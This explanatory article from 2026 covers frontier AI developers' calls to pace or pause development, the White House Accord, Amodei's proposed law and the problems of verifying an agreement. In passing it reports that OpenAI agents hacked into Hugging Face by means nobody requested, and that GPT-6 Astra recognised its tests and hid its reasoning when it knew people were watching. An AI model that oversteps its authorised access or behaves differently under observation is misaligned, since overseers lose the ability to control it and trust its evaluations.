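On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier work (quoted in To Vima). Dawn reports that they thought a meaningful pause would need agreement among several well-funded labs and rules for what would start it, what would end it and who would oversee it. Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026).

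Anthropic gave few details, and some outsiders didn't believe the company. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*).

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

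The statement had 1,134 signers on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later reached 1,386. They included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording. Andrew Trask estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, in figures that Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, so they probably include many people who don't work on AI models.

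The statement attracted so many senior signatories partly because it committed them to so little. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the ability to pause later, not a pause now (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares complained that "emerging risks" could mean either models that escape from a test or machines that wipe out humanity. Zvi agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous, but thought the signatures were worth it.

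In September, Pachocki wrote more bluntly in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted policies like OpenAI's and Anthropic's to become mandatory. He also explained there that OpenAI was directing its research toward recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

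Six days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Two developments had since persuaded him that the industry should slow down. Since about the summer, AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster. In the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents had pursued a goal by means nobody had asked for, and he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

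He proposed three steps:

1. **Outside evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team of evaluators access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

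Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed the plan within two days. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that week, "We can't pause," because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Their companies agreed to four layers of control:

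1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems by accident.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord contains no limit on speed and no penalties. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump* reports that nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method.

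A company could keep every promise in the Accord and still train new models as fast as its chips allowed. The Accord did commit companies to some outside checking, including Meta, whose chief executive had attacked his rivals' talk of "doom" in July. Amodei later counted it as progress on his first step, but it did nothing to advance the second, the one that would have changed the pace of development.

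On 30 November Amodei tried again with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). This time he outlined a law and described what Anthropic was already doing. The table compares the two with the Accord.

| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's own practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Mandatory, with access much like an employee's | Some already at work, with limits on what they see | Promised, with no common standard |
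| Using a much stronger model to build its successor | Not for 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | Not for 14 days | No limit |
| Training or releasing a dangerous model | A regulator can block it | One training run delayed by at least six weeks | No limit |

The law would also require companies to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the law would apply only to frontier companies, and that Amodei didn't say how capable a model would have to be before stricter safety standards applied.

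### What the developers did meanwhile

Amodei's account of the November measures is fairly specific. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Diario TI adds that some of these staff lead capability research, and that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Moving capability staff is a real sacrifice, and more convincing than hiring a new team would have been.

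Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic itself, although the evaluators inside the company should be able to confirm some of it. Amodei also described the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them without breaking a promise.

The 14-day wait is much weaker than the law he wants. Suppose a developer finishes a model that advances the frontier every 90 days. A 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of capability research about 16% of the time, and a 60-day wait would do so two-thirds of the time. With a 90-day wait, the next model would arrive just as the developer could start using the current one. Older models could help with the research throughout, so even a 90-day wait would slow AI development rather than stop it.

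METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, so Amodei was calling for slower progress while his own company's progress was speeding up. That isn't necessarily hypocritical, because the acceleration was one of his reasons for asking. But even regular six-week delays would offset only part of the acceleration. Progress that used to take 52 weeks now takes about 26. With a six-week delay added to every such period, it would take 32 weeks, which is still about 1.6 times as fast as the year before. The delay's real effect is probably smaller, since Mynavi News reports that small-scale research continued during it.

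Other developers offered less. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days before Pachocki's essay. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) says that before the release, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. The testers found that about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Pachocki considered it significantly better aligned than its predecessor. He and the testers could both be right, since a model can be an improvement without anyone being able to show that it is safe.

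OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the Accord but had moved on to GPT-6.2 by November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google's product lead, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also planned for continued growth, including hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on compute, much of it under long contracts. A company could still use the chips to serve customers or do safety research during a slowdown, so these plans are only limited evidence that the two companies don't expect one. But a developer that expected a long slowdown would take a large risk by signing such contracts.

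### Lobbying

A company that wants a binding rule should at least not fight the smaller rules that would make one possible. Mandatory outside audits are an example, because nobody can enforce a limit on the pace of AI development without checking what companies are doing internally. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and prominent critic of the industry, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat such audits in several states, including Massachusetts. He made the accusation a few days before Altman voluntarily agreed to let evaluators in.

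OpenAI could reasonably prefer one national standard to many state laws. According to Axios, it also said it was working on safeguards that governments didn't yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. But if Bores is right, the voluntary measure OpenAI accepted in September, which it could end, is close to a legal requirement it had opposed. That fits poorly with the claim that only the lack of a common rule holds the company back.

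Anthropic's lobbying changed during the autumn. Critics had attacked its leaked October draft of a federal bill partly for overriding too much state law. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every regulation. Zvi, who had attacked the October draft, strongly agreed on both points.

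That is a real improvement, but it appears in an essay rather than a bill. The bill text that Anthropic's lobbyists support in 2027 will be better evidence, especially if Congress offers them a weaker law that would override state laws.

### Did they want the rule?

The simplest interpretation is that these people mean what they say and that competition with their rivals keeps them from slowing down. Pachocki's essay seems to describe a prisoner's dilemma that he is in himself. He stressed that he didn't think greatly accelerating AI research was the right choice for researchers as a group, while explaining why his own company was automating it. Some of Amodei's proposals would also hurt Anthropic. The company told investors that using Claude to build the next Claude strengthens its lead, and a 60- to 90-day wait would restrict that use.

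Amodei has also given reasons besides competition for Anthropic to keep building AI. In January he said he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined. In November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. If everyone paused, the first reason would no longer apply, but the other two would.

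Zvi wants Amodei to answer a question from Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten: would an indefinite pause be desirable if every relevant party took part? Zvi suspects that the answer is no. If so, Anthropic wants a rule that slows everyone down but would oppose one that made everyone stop. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed permanently outlawing superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A developer racing only because of its rivals should find such a ban attractive if it covered all of them.

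A more cynical interpretation is that the companies asked because they expected a refusal, which would let them look responsible and blame governments for the race without giving anything up. This was plausible in June, when Anthropic proposed a global agreement with few details to an administration that had resisted international rules. If it were true, companies would do nothing on their own and would become vaguer as the chance of success rose. But OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed something down voluntarily, and Amodei's proposals had become more detailed by the end of November, when power was about to shift in Washington and Democrats were calling for restrictions. The interpretation therefore looks wrong for Anthropic, though it is harder to dismiss for companies whose leaders endorsed the September plan and then did little that outsiders can see.

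Some critics also suspect that the leaders want rules that keep others out. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that new companies couldn't afford to comply, and questions whether the evaluators are independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Karnofsky co-founded before he joined Anthropic. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

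The objection that Amodei's proposed law would hurt new companies is weak, because the law would exempt any company that isn't at the frontier. A small company would have to comply only once it had built one of the strongest models in the world, and by then it would have spent far more on chips than on legal costs. A limit on the pace of AI development would also slow the leader first, which would help rivals catch up.

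Other parts of the plan do protect the leaders. Amodei wants stricter export controls on chips, which would hold back Chinese companies whose cheap, downloadable models compete with Claude. If American companies were allowed to coordinate their pace, they could use that permission to compete less on other things too. In the September essay, Amodei promised that companies would keep their commercial advantage and the United States would keep its lead under coordinated pacing. Someone can sincerely want a safer industry and also want to stay in first place, and this plan would serve both aims. Karpf thinks that is enough reason not to let AI companies regulate themselves, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

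The endorsements don't help much in choosing between these views. Musk's company was behind, and trailing companies gain when the leader slows down.

### "They could just stop"

The Next Web reports that the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky responded to the July statement by writing, "It is their company. They could just stop." That was true of Amodei, who controls Anthropic with the other founders, but most of the signers could resign and had no power to stop their companies. Asking the government was also one of the few ways they could affect companies other than their own.

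Anthropic had answered this objection in June. It granted that one lab could pause immediately, but thought this "accomplishes much less", because it would change which lab was ahead without giving society a way to decide how fast development should go. Rodriguez adds that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers every week.

That is a good answer to someone who wants one company to stop for years, but not to someone who wants each company to slow down as much as it can. OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that they can pause for weeks without collapsing, and in Gan's race model a lone lab's restraint still removes some of the danger. A company that is a few months ahead could perhaps take two or three six-week delays before it lost its lead, and losing the lead would not necessarily put it out of business.

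After September, Sinofsky's objection could be made more strongly, because the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said publicly, in the same weekend, that they wanted to pace the frontier. Any of these companies could have offered to postpone its next training run for as long as the others postponed theirs. It would have lost nothing if the others refused, and the offer would have shown who was sincere. Lawyers might have objected that the offer looked like an invitation to collude, which is one reason good will alone isn't enough for a working agreement.

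### What a working agreement would need

**Verification.** Each party has to be able to see that the others have slowed down. Negotiators of earlier arms treaties set limits on things they could observe. The New Indian Express gives the example of the 1963 test ban, which covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because nobody could reliably detect underground tests from a distance. Amodei offers the SALT agreements on missiles as a model for limiting AI self-improvement. Countries can count missiles by satellite, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

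Inspectors could start by counting chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40% of that in practice. It can do about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 29 days. If an agreement banned runs of that size, inspectors could tell from the chip count that the company was able to break it, but not whether it had. The company could also do the same run on a tenth of its chips in less than ten months, while the rest served customers. Inspectors would therefore also have to monitor what the chips were doing.

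Better methods would also undermine the limit. If a developer can match an existing model with a fiftieth of the compute, as Magic says it did, it can stay far below the limit and still reach the capability that the limit was supposed to prevent. Amodei prefers to set thresholds by what a model can do, but that is hard to measure when a model recognises its tests, as Astra often did. Nathan Lambert argues in *ModelTalk*, with Schneider and Sun, that nobody can measure the frontier at all. That may be too strong, since tests can still show that one model is much better at hacking than another, but a legal threshold needs more precision.

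Evaluators inside the companies are the most promising partial solution, because they can read training plans and ask staff what a run is for. By the end of 2026, such evaluators were working at Anthropic, and OpenAI had run a pilot. Zvi thinks neither company gives them the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. These arrangements don't extend to China, and there is still no accepted way to check how another country uses its data centres.

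American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Companies that agreed to train fewer models or release them later could face lawsuits, even if their motive was safety. The Associated Press article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that Amodei therefore suggested government waivers. Hanley and Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

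The Accord provides for regular meetings about safety standards. These are easier to defend than an agreement about speed, but the Accord's reported terms don't include a waiver. A law like the one Amodei outlined in November would mostly avoid the problem. Companies don't need permission to obey a waiting period that Congress imposes on all of them, and they wouldn't need to discuss their release dates with each other. But a law is harder to get, because Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

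**Chinese participation.** An American rule could work without China for a while. According to Amodei, American frontier models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose American developers released two generations of models a year and a 90-day wait delayed each by the full 90 days. The United States would lose about six months of its lead each year, so a 12-month lead would last two years if Chinese developers kept their pace. The real loss would be smaller, because companies could do other work during the wait. A 12-month lead would allow roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but not a longer slowdown.

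China's first response was hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping called the September proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei had given them some grounds for this by asking for both cooperation with China and tighter controls on its chips in the same essay. He thinks the controls make a slowdown safer for the United States, but they also make it easier for Chinese leaders to believe that China would have to slow down while America kept its lead.

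The New Indian Express describes a two-player race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one scenario, the leader pauses while the other player sprints to catch up. The scenario ends when the player who is behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, but restricting that player's chips doesn't end it. If the model is right, sharing evidence about incidents like the Hugging Face attack could do more than export controls to bring China into a joint slowdown. The US and Chinese governments have made a small start on sharing such information. During a state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
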